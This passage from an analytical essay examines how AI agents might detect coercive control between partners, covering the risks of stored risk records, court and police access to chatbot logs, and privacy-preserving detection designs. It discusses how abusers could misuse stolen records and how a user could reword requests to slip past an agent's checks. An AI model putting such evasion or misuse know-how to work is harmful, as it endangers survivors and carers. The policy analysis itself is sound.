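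The obvious use of a stolen record is blackmail. A thief could threaten to send it to a man's employer, his family or the other side in a custody dispute. At the rates used earlier, the accusation would be false for most people on the list, but an innocent carer might still pay because he couldn't easily prove that the company's label was wrong.

Stolen records would also endanger the people in them. If the records linked each user to a partner, a single theft would expose both. A man looking for a woman who had left him could search for her name instead of reading through the logs. A record that correctly identified her as a survivor could be the most dangerous entry, especially if it mentioned where she planned to go.

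Refusing to label users does not remove the danger if the company keeps raw logs, because a thief could run a language model on them to produce a similar list. But the thief would have to process all the conversations, and the labels would be his own guesses. A list stolen from the company would be more credible, because a blackmailer could present it as the result of a professional safety assessment.

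Raw logs contain much more detail than the labels, so the worst case is a breach that exposes both. The thief could then use the labels to choose whose conversations to read first. A company could reduce this risk by storing the labels separately from names and conversations, but an agent can use a label only if some system can link it to the right account, and an attacker who gained control of that system could link them too. Keeping the record only on the user's device would avoid a central list but leave it on the phone that the partner can unlock.

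## Disclosure to courts and police

A record can also leave the company lawfully. A court can order the user or the provider to hand it over, police can ask for it in an emergency, and the provider can report a user without being asked.

### Who can obtain a record

| Route | Who starts it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the user's phone or computer | Police | Usually a warrant or the user's permission |
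| Disclosure in a lawsuit | The other side | A rule or court order that makes the user produce relevant evidence |
| Legal demand to the provider | Police, prosecutors or a litigant | A subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the data |
| Emergency request to the provider | Police | In the US, the provider's agreement that someone is in serious danger |
| Voluntary referral to police | The provider | A decision under its own policy |

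Police may not need to contact the provider to read a user's chats. In Missouri, a man suspected of damaging 17 cars let officers search his phone, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he was responsible. He later pleaded guilty. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* takes this case from a Washington Post review, which found chatbot conversations cited in 12 civil and criminal cases over two years. The real number could be much higher, because investigators and litigants don't present everything they collect.

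Governments also request data directly from providers, though so far not often. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. These figures exclude anything that police and litigants obtained from users' own devices.

In the United States, the main law on demands to providers is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which treats the content of communications differently from other records about a customer. Police generally need a warrant to get content. They can get basic details such as a name, login times and a payment method with a subpoena, and other records with a court order that is easier to obtain than a warrant. Someone suing a user normally can't get content from the provider and has to seek it from the user. If the provider believes in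 good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, it may give police content or other records without a warrant, but it doesn't have to. For example, police looking for a missing woman might ask for her husband's recent conversations.

Congress had email and remote data storage in mind when it passed the Act, so whether it applies to chatbots is debatable. A risk record is even harder to classify. The Act defines content as information about the substance or meaning of a communication, and a note such as "User monitors his wife's spending" seems to fit that definition. A bare score reveals much less about any message, so a litigant could argue that it is an ordinary business record. If a court agreed, an abusive husband's lawyer might be able to get his wife's score from the provider but not the conversations that would explain it.

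The European Union also gives content more protection, but links that protection to the seriousness of the offence. Its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider based or represented in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve an order for content, and the offence must have a maximum sentence of at least three years, except for some listed crimes. Ireland's coercive control offence carries up to five years, so it would qualify. A provider covered by the Regulation must answer an emergency order, whereas an American provider can refuse an emergency request.

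### When a court suspends deletion

Deleting conversations may not prevent their disclosure. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news publishers, which were suing the company over copyright, had asked for the order because the deleted conversations might contain evidence.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers using OpenAI's developer interface (API). It suspended the company's usual practice of removing deleted chats within 30 days. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose conversations OpenAI never stored. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused because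 it thought it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended it as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving the output of accounts linked to a list of named websites, wherever the users were. In October 2025, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access.

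Suppose that in June 2025 a woman in Ohio deleted a chat about a refuge. Her partner could no longer have found it in her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy and might still have it. OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations, which would presumably include a warrant in an unrelated case. If she had lived in Leeds, OpenAI would no longer have had to keep the copy after September.

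The publishers wanted evidence about copyright, not relationships, but their case shows that a provider can't guarantee when it will delete anything it stores, including risk records. A litigant in another case could ask a court to preserve safety flags as well as conversations.

### Whether chats are privileged

Conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged, meaning a court can't force the client to reveal them. In February 2026, an American federal judge considered whether conversations with an AI system are privileged too. The defendant, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these conversations when they searched his home.

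Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read a defendant's conversations with Claude. He found that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and the conversations weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including government regulators. A further reason was that the defendant hadn't used Claude on his lawyers' instructions, although Rakoff thought this point was less clear-cut. He also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation, because the lawyers had neither written the documents nor asked for them.

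Rakoff said he knew of no earlier case on the question, and other courts may disagree with him. He declined to follow a 2021 decision from the same district that protected material a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs his ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which it describes as protecting work product made with AI.

Under the ruling, if a survivor asks her agent to organise her evidence before she has found a lawyer, her partner's lawyers might be able to read the result. She would have a better claim to privilege if a lawyer had told her to use the agent. Rakoff also said that the defendant gave up any privilege in his lawyers' advice by sharing it with Claude. An agent with access to a survivor's email could read her lawyer's advice without her typing anything, and the ruling doesn't settle whether she would then lose privilege too.

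A risk record would have an even weaker claim to privilege, because the company writes it for its own purposes and the user may not know it exists.

Rakoff quoted another judge, who had written in the OpenAI copyright case that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. This argument doesn't apply to the affected person, because her partner, not she, gave the agent her card payments and appointments.

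People who sue can also have their own chatbot conversations used against them. World Journal's *和ChatGPT談心變呈堂證供 至少1案定罪*, a Chinese-language summary of the Washington Post's reporting, describes a teenager who sued several social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health. His conversations with ChatGPT became part of the public record, including one where he tried to make sense of his father's remark about settlement money. His lawyer said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist, his parents or his friends, without realising that they could end up in a report by the defendants' expert. Survivors who ask a family court for protection could have their conversations exposed in the same way.

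### The record in a custody dispute

Suppose the controlling user and his partner separate and go to court over where their daughter should live. His partner had noticed that he always seemed to know where she had been. If the court orders him to produce his agent's history, she will have his dated requests for calendar alerts, lists of her spending and notes of her late evenings.

This could help her a great deal. He could no longer deny that he had monitored her, so they would argue instead about whether she had agreed to it and what happened when she objected. The history can't show either, but she can give evidence about both. She first has to know that he used an agent, though. If he deleted the conversations before anyone asked for them, the provider may be unwilling or unable to release its copies to her.

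A survivor's own account history could harm her in a similar dispute. Her partner's lawyer could point out that she asked for lists of his card payments and kept notes of when he came home. If the provider had also flagged her for monitoring him, the lawyer could present the flag as a neutral expert's finding. The carer could face the same problem if his wife's sister, whose invitation he declined, went to court to take over his wife's care.

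The table uses the six-tactic inventory from the earlier example, in which each 1 marks a tactic that the detector thinks it has found.

| User | What the inventory might contain | Who could use it against the user | What the full messages would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling user | 111100 | His former partner | The dates, and the repeated monitoring |
| Carer | 111110 | His wife's sister | The diagnosis and the missed appointments |
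| Survivor | 110000, or 111100 if the detector confused whose affairs were involved | Her abusive partner | His threats, but also her doubts, her plans and her lawyer's advice |

The carer and the survivor would both need the full messages to explain their inventories. Disclosing them could harm the survivor, who might have to show her partner's lawyer the entry in which she wondered whether she was the controlling one, or the address she was planning to move to. A court can restrict who sees such material, but she would have to ask it to and rely on everyone involved to obey.

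A judge should give the detector's inventory very little weight when the messages it came from are available. The inventory is an opinion about those messages, not independent evidence, and the parties can't question the system that produced it. Nobody has measured that system's error rate for coercive control.

A judge risks treating a flag from the detector as independent evidence of control. Suppose a judge thinks, from the other evidence, that there is a 30% chance that a parent was controlling. If a flag multiplied the odds by 21, as Magnet's did in tests on phishing and petrol bombs, the chance would rise to 90%, and the flag could decide the case. But in a custody dispute, the realistic alternative is often that the parent kept similar records for an innocent reason. If the detector flags those parents as often as controlling ones, the chance should stay at 30%.

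If the messages no longer exist, the inventory may be the only record left, and neither side can check it. To make a risk record more reliable as evidence, a provider would have to store the messages behind each entry, the date, and the version of the model that made the judgement, which would remove most of the privacy gained by storing only ones and zeros. A provider that wants to keep little data should design the record for its own safety decisions and state plainly that it is unsuitable as evidence, although a court could still order the provider to produce it.

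### When OpenAI contacts the police

A provider can also report a user without a court demand. OpenAI does so when its reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI says the most serious cases first go to a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.

OpenAI has treated suicide differently. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company, in an earlier description of its policy, said it didn't automatically refer suicide cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

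One referral led to a conviction in a partner abuse case. World Journal reports that in May 2026 the FBI passed on a report from OpenAI about a Florida man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he intended to rape and shoot his former girlfriend. Police identified the woman and learned that she had been getting anonymous, harassing texts since the break-up. They arrested the man, who pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

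This case is good evidence that a provider's report can protect someone, but weaker evidence for cross-session detection. The man stated his intention openly more than once, so a system that read each conversation separately could have recognised the danger. The police could also contact a former girlfriend and check text messages. The controlling user's requests, by contrast, include no threat, and his partner may still live with him.

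### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the attacker eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. The company decided against a referral because it hadn't found "credible and imminent planning".

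OpenAI also argued for caution in general, saying that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example when police arrive unannounced (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). But after the shooting, chief executive Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police, DW reported.

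Victims' families and others have sued OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes complaints alleging that an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it. OpenAI disputes parts of this account, including the claim that its chief global affairs officer was involved in the decision. British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in September. No court has decided whether OpenAI was legally responsible.

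The province is also trying to get the attacker's conversations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that its attorney general complained that OpenAI wouldn't provide them, although the company had shared information with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. If a provincial government has to go to court for such records, a woman in a custody dispute can't expect to get her former partner's records just by asking the company.

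O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider a referral. Under the new criteria, she wrote, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point users to local support and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

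OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. The attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Such detection also reduces privacy, because a company can recognise a returning user only if it keeps identifying information about people it has banned. It would keep this information even about a carer it had banned by mistake.

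The looser criteria could also affect cases of coercive control. If a user doesn't have to mention a target or a plan, reviewers will rely more on other signs, which might include weeks of requests about a partner's movements. OpenAI hasn't said that it refers such cases, and its stated threshold is still an imminent and credible risk. But a company that keeps risk records for one purpose could later use them for referrals without collecting anything more.

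Canada may also change the law. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports that Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament at the end of September, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Bruno's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) adds that companies would have to publish safety plans with evidence of whether their measures work. Bruno warns that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police and threaten privacy, but that the public can't tell whether a company's system works if the company privately sets its own reporting threshold.

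### Whether a provider has a duty to act

A duty to report is easiest to justify when a company already knows about a specific danger. OpenAI had detected the Tumbler Ridge account, reviewed it and considered calling the police. Its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public, but left the decision to the company (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). If someone will probably die unless the company calls the police, the user's privacy seems a poor reason not to call.

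Supporters of a duty often compare AI companies with therapists, who in many places must warn a person whom a patient credibly threatens. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* quotes two law professors who doubt the comparison. Bryan Choi says that current law doesn't recognise the same "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user. Chinmayi Sharma notes that AI companies lack therapists' licences, training in assessing threats and strict professional standards. A legislature could resolve Choi's objection by changing the law, but Sharma's would remain because a new duty wouldn't make companies any better at recognising danger.

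A provider could try to improve detection by looking at more history. In the same article, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat, because a novelist and a murderer may ask the same question. This is a serious argument for keeping records, but it assumes that the two people's requests will differ over time. A novelist may eventually ask about chapters and publishers, but the carer's requests stay the same as the controlling user's.

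If 1% of users were controlling someone, more than 80% of flags would be false alarms at Magnet's error rates, so a provider that reported every flag would mostly give the police the names of innocent people. Human reviewers could clear some of these people, such as parents of small children, but probably not the carer.

A correct report can also put the affected person in danger. If police visit a controlling man at home, he may assume that his partner called them, and she may be alone with him after they leave. Officers could try to speak to her alone first, but to do that safely they would need to know when he is out and whether he reads her messages. A report based on his account might give them her name and address but not how to reach her safely.

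The affected person may also not want the police involved. Research on mandatory reporting supports this concern. Some American states require professionals such as doctors to report partner violence. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy et al., 2020) surveyed survivors who had contacted a national hotline. Roughly a third had avoided asking someone for help because they feared a report, and most of those who had been reported on said it made their situation worse. People who contact a hotline may have had worse experiences than other survivors, and a report by a doctor isn't the same as one by a software company. But a doctor can warn a patient before she speaks and ask what would keep her safe, whereas the affected person in this case hasn't spoken to the provider at all.

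These objections are much weaker against a report like the one in Florida, where a man described a plan to kill a particular woman. The provider had the plan in his own words, the harm would have been irreversible, and the police could check what he said against other evidence. A duty to report only explicit and serious threats would cover that case without requiring the provider to keep a history of every user who asks about a partner's calendar.

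A broader duty would also change what companies choose to look for. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely heavily on OpenAI having flagged the account, because without the flag it would be much harder to argue that the company knew of the danger. A company with a file of suspected controlling users would face the same argument whenever one of them hurt someone. Its lawyers might advise it to report many more people, or to stop looking for controlling behaviour.

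## Ways to detect control while keeping less

A company that keeps no file of suspected users has less for a thief to steal or a court to demand. It can still look for signs of control while an agent works, though it will miss some cases. The designs differ mainly in what data remains after the agent finishes a task. The table applies them to the three example users, using the six-tactic list and four-tactic threshold from the earlier Magnet illustration.

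| Design | What remains after the task | Controlling user | Carer | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the single request | Nothing new | Questioned about four of his five tasks | The same | Left alone, if the agent knows whose accounts are hers |
| Check of the whole session | Nothing new | No further help, since each session holds one tactic | The same | Better understood if she explains herself |
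| Check that reads existing memory | Nothing new, but the history must already exist | Recognised in week 6 | Mistaken for him in week 6 | Depends on whose affairs the model thinks each task concerns |
| Notes with a 30-day limit | Up to a month of signals | Missed | Not flagged | Probably not flagged |
| Score that fades | A few numbers and dates | Depends on the threshold | The same | Depends on the threshold |
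| Aggregate analysis | Totals and descriptions of groups | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |

### Checking a single request

In the simplest method, the agent checks only whether its current task would monitor or restrict another adult, and whether that adult knows about it. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the user is abusive, so it has no such judgment to store.

In week 1, the controlling user asks for an alert on his partner's calendar, and the agent can see that the calendar isn't his. It could ask whether she knows, and it could also offer a version that needs her consent, such as a sharing invitation she can accept or ignore. The agent could hold back the weekly list of her card payments until she approves it through her bank, and delay the phone transfer until she confirms it with the phone company. In week 6, it could draft the message to her sister and leave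 it for the partner to send.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a similar separation for agents in general. The model proposes an action, a system outside the model authorises it, and high-risk actions need independent verification. In a household, the calendar service or the bank could authorise the action. Her permission would then be stored in her own settings, where she could withdraw it, and the agent would not need to keep a file on either of them.

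The carer gets the same questions, which are little trouble for him. But his wife may accept the calendar invitation today and forget it tomorrow, and an agent that keeps nothing would have to ask again. If he has legal authority over her finances, the agent could store a narrow permission, such as "may view card payments until March". This is still personal data, but it records his authority rather than a suspicion about him.

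The definition of monitoring matters a great deal for the survivor. If the agent required consent for every note about another adult, she would have to tell her partner about her log of his threats. The check therefore has to exempt notes of what the user sees and hears at home. But that exemption also covers the controlling user's task in week 8, which is to note the evenings his partner comes home late. It is hard to see how a check that looks at only one request could stop his note and allow hers.

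Notifying the affected person is riskier than asking the user. An automatic notice about the joint-card list would reveal to the survivor's partner that she is watching the account. A notice to the controlling user's partner might arrive while he is holding her phone, and he might accuse her of complaining. The agent can't tell when a notice is safe. A reasonable rule would be to rely on notices that the service sends to everyone, such as "Tom can now see your calendar", and never to mention suspected abuse.

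Consent can also be coerced or faked. The controlling user might stand over his partner while she accepts the invitation, or accept it himself if he knows her passcode. He can also rephrase a request in a new session, where the agent has no record of his earlier attempts.

The check leaves no risk record, but the conversation may remain in his chat history and the provider's logs. If the agent asked "Does she know?" and he typed "No", a court could order him to produce that answer. To avoid creating a risk record by accident, the company would also have to stop the agent's ordinary memory from saving "User's partner doesn't know about the spending list".

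### Reading the whole session

A check can also cover everything said earlier in the same session. This helps when a user reveals his purpose first and asks for something ordinary later. OpenAI reported safer responses in long single conversations of this kind.

The check would add nothing in the controlling user's case, because each of his five sessions contains only one tactic. It would detect more if he set up the alert, the card list and the phone transfer in one evening. But a carer is at least as likely to do that, perhaps the day after the diagnosis. The carer would probably mention the diagnosis in the same session, which might reassure the agent, though a controlling user could invent one.

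The survivor benefits most if she explains why she wants the log. The agent can then understand her request without keeping a memory of it after the session. She would have to explain again in the next session, which is tiresome but leaves her partner less to find.

When the agent opens the partner's calendar to set up the alert, it may read an appointment with a solicitor or a domestic abuse service. That is strong evidence of control, but using it is dangerous because a sudden refusal, or an explanation that mentions the appointment, could reveal her plans to the controlling user. It is safer for the agent to ignore her private entries and apply the same consent rule whatever the calendar contains.

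How long a session lasts also matters. In Isak and Dressman's tests, the detector that judged each session separately caught fewer than half of the attacks. An always-on agent might treat two months of work as one session. The detector would then catch much more, but the company could no longer claim that it kept nothing, because the session would be a record of those two months. A promise to forget everything after each session does little for privacy unless the company also limits how long a session can run.

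### Reading memory without storing a verdict

Suppose the controlling user has ordinary memory switched on, containing his earlier tasks. In week 6 he asks the agent to decline the sister's invitation. A separate checking model searches the memory for tasks about the same woman and finds the calendar alert, the card list and the phone transfer. It concludes that the four requests together could narrow her freedom and sends the agent a single instruction, to ask whether she wants to decline. The system then deletes the conclusion.

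This creates no risk record, but it works only because the agent has kept five weeks of tasks about her. Her partner can still read that history, and a thief or a litigant can try to get it. Anyone with access to it could run the same check and produce the verdict the company chose not to keep.

The privacy cost therefore depends on why the history exists. If the user wanted memory for his own convenience, the check adds very little to what the company already holds. If the company turned memory on by default or kept it longer so that the check would work, all the extra history counts towards the privacy cost of detection.

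Deleting the verdict helps users whom the check misjudges. The model would probably still flag the carer as possibly controlling in week 6, but no saved flag would affect how it interprets his next request. If he uploaded proof of his legal authority in week 7, the next check could take it into account. But he might have to answer the same question every time. The agent could save his answer as an ordinary memory that he can see, although the controlling user could save the same answer.

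Retrieval may also fail. The memory systems that Xu and colleagues tested passed on the marked disclosure about 30% of the time at best. If each of the controlling user's three earlier tasks had a 30% chance of being retrieved, independently of the others, the check would find all three less than 3% of the time. A purpose-built check should do much better, because it could search for everything about one person, while the systems in the experiment searched for memories relevant to a harmless question.

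It may also be better to keep the checking model apart from the model that replies, because a single model told to consider a user's past for safety reasons might mention too much of it. When Xu and colleagues invited four models to use earlier context, their use of the marked disclosure rose by 27 to 41 points on a 100-point scale, and on average their answers went further beyond what the request called for. The researchers suggest attaching limits to each memory, such as an expiry date or a requirement to ask before using it. With such limits, the agent could use a partner's card payments for the weekly list without drawing on them in other replies.

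The agent has to remember some of the history because it is still acting on it. In week 6, for example, it is still running the calendar alert and the weekly card list. A check that read only the running tasks and the new request would find three of the six tactics without opening any old conversations. It would miss the completed phone transfer, so it would stay below the threshold of four. However, a cancelled alert would stop counting immediately, which is fairer than keeping it in an inventory permanently.

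A company that discards every verdict also loses the means to study its mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that safe systems keep errors visible, let people contest them and learn from near misses. If the carer complained that the agent kept questioning him, staff would find no decision to review. They could rerun the check on his history, but a language model might give a different answer the second time.

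### Notes that expire and scores that fade

Kasneci and Kasneci want companies to judge safety over a series of interactions, and they list a "persistent safety state" among the feasible controls. They also want memory to be minimal, time-bounded and revocable. These aims conflict, and partial retention is an attempt to satisfy both by keeping only some signals for a limited time.

One way to keep less is to give each note an expiry date. Suppose the limit is 30 days and the controlling user makes each request on the first day of its week. When he asks for the message to the sister in week 6, his first task is 35 days old and its note has expired. The detector still has the card list, the phone transfer and the new request, which makes three tactics. By week 8, the card list has expired too, but the new monitoring task brings the total back to three.

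| What the detector stores | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics that never expire | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tactics with a 30-day limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tactics whose weight halves every 30 days | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.34 | 2.69 | 2.63 |

With the 30-day limit, the detector never flags him. A 36-day limit would have flagged him in week 6, but it would still miss an abuser who adds tactics more slowly. If someone adds a new tactic every g days and the detector needs k tactics to raise a flag, it has to keep each signal for at least (k − 1) × g days. For one new tactic a month and a threshold of four, that is about three months.

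The company could lower the threshold to three. It would then flag the controlling user in week 4, and the carer with him.

Expiry protects people whom the detector misreads at random. In the earlier example of an innocent user who triggers tactics by chance, a 30-day limit would cut the risk of a flag within two years from about 64% to less than 1%. The carer also avoids a flag, but only because his requests arrive on the same days as the controlling user's, so the detector misses the controlling user too.

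A thief who copied the notes once would get about a month of signals instead of years. A court could still order the company to stop deleting signals. If the company wrote each month's summary from the previous one, information from week 1 could also survive indefinitely under a new date. The limit works only if each signal keeps its original date.

To make the entries in an inventory like Magnet's expire, the company could replace each 1 with the date when the user last triggered that tactic. A litigant would learn more from the date than from a bare 1, but much less than from the messages.

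Such an inventory could be fairer if the detector recorded a tactic only when the affected person had not approved the task through her own account. If the carer's wife approved the alert, the card list and the phone transfer, his inventory would hold only the declined invitation and the note of her late evenings. If the controlling user's partner approved nothing, he would reach the threshold. This would distinguish the two men, but only if both women could refuse freely. An abuser who forced his partner to approve everything would have fewer tactics recorded than a carer whose wife no longer understood the invitation and so could not approve declining it.

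Gradual decay avoids the sudden loss of a signal on day 31. If each signal loses half its weight every h days, then after d days its weight is:

weight = 2^(−d/h)

The last row of the table shows the sum of the tactics' weights, with h set at 30. Only the latest use of each tactic counts, so the detector needs to store just six dates. A threshold of 2.5 would flag the controlling user in week 6, when his total is 2.69. If he then stopped, his total would fall below 0.7 within two months of his last request. That decline is appropriate whether he has changed his behaviour or the detector misjudged him.

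An even smaller record would hold a single running total that rises by 1 with each signal and fades over time. But a weekly card list alone would raise that total to 2.57 in the third week, so the total would not distinguish one repeated task from several kinds of control.

Decay also makes gradual control harder to detect. A carer who made three of the requests on one evening would score 3 immediately. A man who added one tactic every two months would never score above about 1.3, although his partner might have lost as much freedom by the end of the year.

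### Storage on the device and sealed servers

A provider could instead leave the history on the user's phone or computer and run the check there. This works with any of the designs above. The detector flags the same users, but the provider holds no central list for a thief to copy and has no records to hand over. The police could still search the device, and a cloud backup could recreate a central copy.

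However, the controlling user owns the device that is supposed to check him. He could erase the notes, switch to another agent or try different wordings until one passed the check. Because either man can edit the file, the carer could also correct a false note himself, which is an advantage.

Phones may also be too weak to run the best models. Sealed servers, which operators design to process a request without reading or keeping it, partly solve this problem. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes two versions. Apple handles the requests it can on the device and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, which it says uses the data only to fulfil the request and doesn't give Apple access to it. This protection doesn't apply if a user chooses to send a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT. Meta's Incognito Chat similarly uses servers that process a question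 only to answer it and store nothing.

These servers suit checks of a single request or session, which require no data from earlier sessions. Axios points out that Apple's approach limits how much history the company can use for personalisation, and the same limit applies to detection. For the server to recognise the controlling user in week 6, the phone would have to store his earlier tasks and send them to the sealed server with the new one. The tasks would remain on the phone even if the server then deleted its copy.

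Neither arrangement protects the survivor from a partner who has her unlocked phone. Sealed processing keeps the company from reading her conversations, but anyone holding the phone can still read the answers. If the agent keeps its history on the device, the partner can open that history or ask the agent to summarise it. An incognito conversation leaves him less to find afterwards, but it doesn't help if he is watching the screen, has installed spyware, or becomes suspicious because she uses incognito mode.

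### The dispute over scanning on devices

Checking people on their own devices has been controversial. In August 2021, Apple proposed software that would search users' photos for known images of child abuse before the phone uploaded them to iCloud. Two months later, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued against the whole approach, which they call client-side scanning, in *Bugs in our Pockets*. The 14 signatories included some of the best-known figures in cryptography and computer security.

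Their basic objection is that a scanner on a phone acts against the phone's owner, unlike antivirus software, which protects the owner. Once it is installed, only a policy decision stops a government from adding new targets, and a software update could extend it from images to text. They cite Green Dam, software that China required on new computers from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. It was also so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

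A check for controlling behaviour could be abused in the same way. Software that recognises when a man is tracking his wife has to understand messages about where people are and whom they meet. A government could redirect it to find people hiding a journalist.

Abelson and colleagues expected scanning text to produce many false alarms. Europol, the EU's police agency, was searching messages for drugs and guns with a list of about 5,000 words. They wrote that using such a list on everyone's phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. They also warned that people send so many messages each day that even one error in a thousand would leave millions for staff to assess. Language models interpret context much better than a word list does, so the first objection is weaker now than it was in 2021. The carer is a harder case, because a model can interpret every word of his requests correctly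 and still misjudge him.

They also list abusive partners and controlling relatives among the people who might exploit a scanner. For example, an abuser could learn from an alert about intimate photos that his partner was sending them to someone else. They think violence against women and child protection are too complex for a simple rule of "thirty strikes and you're out", which is a fair criticism of any detector that counts tactics.

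Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds no matter who receives the alert, even if the software only asks the user to reconsider. This seems right about security, since faulty or redirected code is dangerous whatever its original purpose, but it is less convincing about false accusations. If the phone asks the carer whether his wife knows about the card list and tells nobody else, nobody else learns of a mistaken suspicion.

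An agent also differs from a photo scanner because it has to read a request to carry it out, so checking the request searches nothing that the user hasn't already given the agent. The objection becomes much stronger if the check opens messages or files that the task doesn't need, or reports what it finds. A company could reduce the danger by publishing the check, limiting it to the current task and giving it no way to send out results. Users would still have to trust that a later update didn't change this.

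Apple delayed its system after researchers attacked the image-matching method, and abandoned it in December 2022. Earlier that year, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors in British signals intelligence, had replied that they had found no reason why such scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. One of their examples was a language model that runs entirely on the device, warns a child who may be the target of grooming and encourages them to report the conversation. That design helps the person using the device, whereas a detector on the controlling user's phone would be meant to protect someone else from him, so it couldn't rely on his cooperation. On the survivor's phone, a similar warning might help her recognise the control, provided her partner didn't see it.

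### Counting patterns without marking people

A provider can also learn how often people make certain requests without deciding anything about an individual. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model summarises each conversation in a sample and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and asks a model to describe the rest. Another model then removes descriptions that still contain private information. Staff see only the remaining descriptions and the totals. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat the analysis often.

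None of the three example users would receive a mark. Each might add one conversation to a group such as "requests to track a family member's spending". The company could see how large that group was, how often users said the relative had agreed, and what the agent usually did.

Those totals could improve the check of single requests. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups where Anthropic's safety classifiers disagreed with a second model's concern scores. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because these contain a lot of personal information, as banned attempts to track people often do. They had also missed many sexually explicit texts when users asked for a translation. A similar comparison might reveal that an agent kept questioning people who booked hospital appointments for a parent, or that it overlooked tracking requests in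 Hindi. However, Tamkin and colleagues treated the second model's scores as correct, so the comparison would miss errors that both models made, such as wrongly flagging carers.

The wording of the question can also produce false reports of control. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model forced to find a problem in every conversation will find one. If analysts asked "How is this user controlling their partner?", they would get a description of control even for a couple planning a holiday, so they would need to allow the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic also acknowledges that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". According to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

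The method can't replace cross-session detection. Each study in Anthropic's 2026 programme drew its own random sample of about 250,000 conversations. If a study took one conversation in a hundred, the chance of including all five of the controlling user's sessions would be one in ten billion. Even if all five were included, the analysis would treat them as separate conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also say that the tool can't establish what a user intends and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. The tool could count requests for records of a partner's card payments, but not how many of the people making them were abusive.

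A company can also remove the protections. When Anthropic uses the tool for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say the company takes no automatic action on these results alone. In that mode, however, a group called "monitoring a spouse" would be a list of suspects that included the carer. To keep aggregate analysis from creating risk records, the company would have to rule out using this mode for suspected control.

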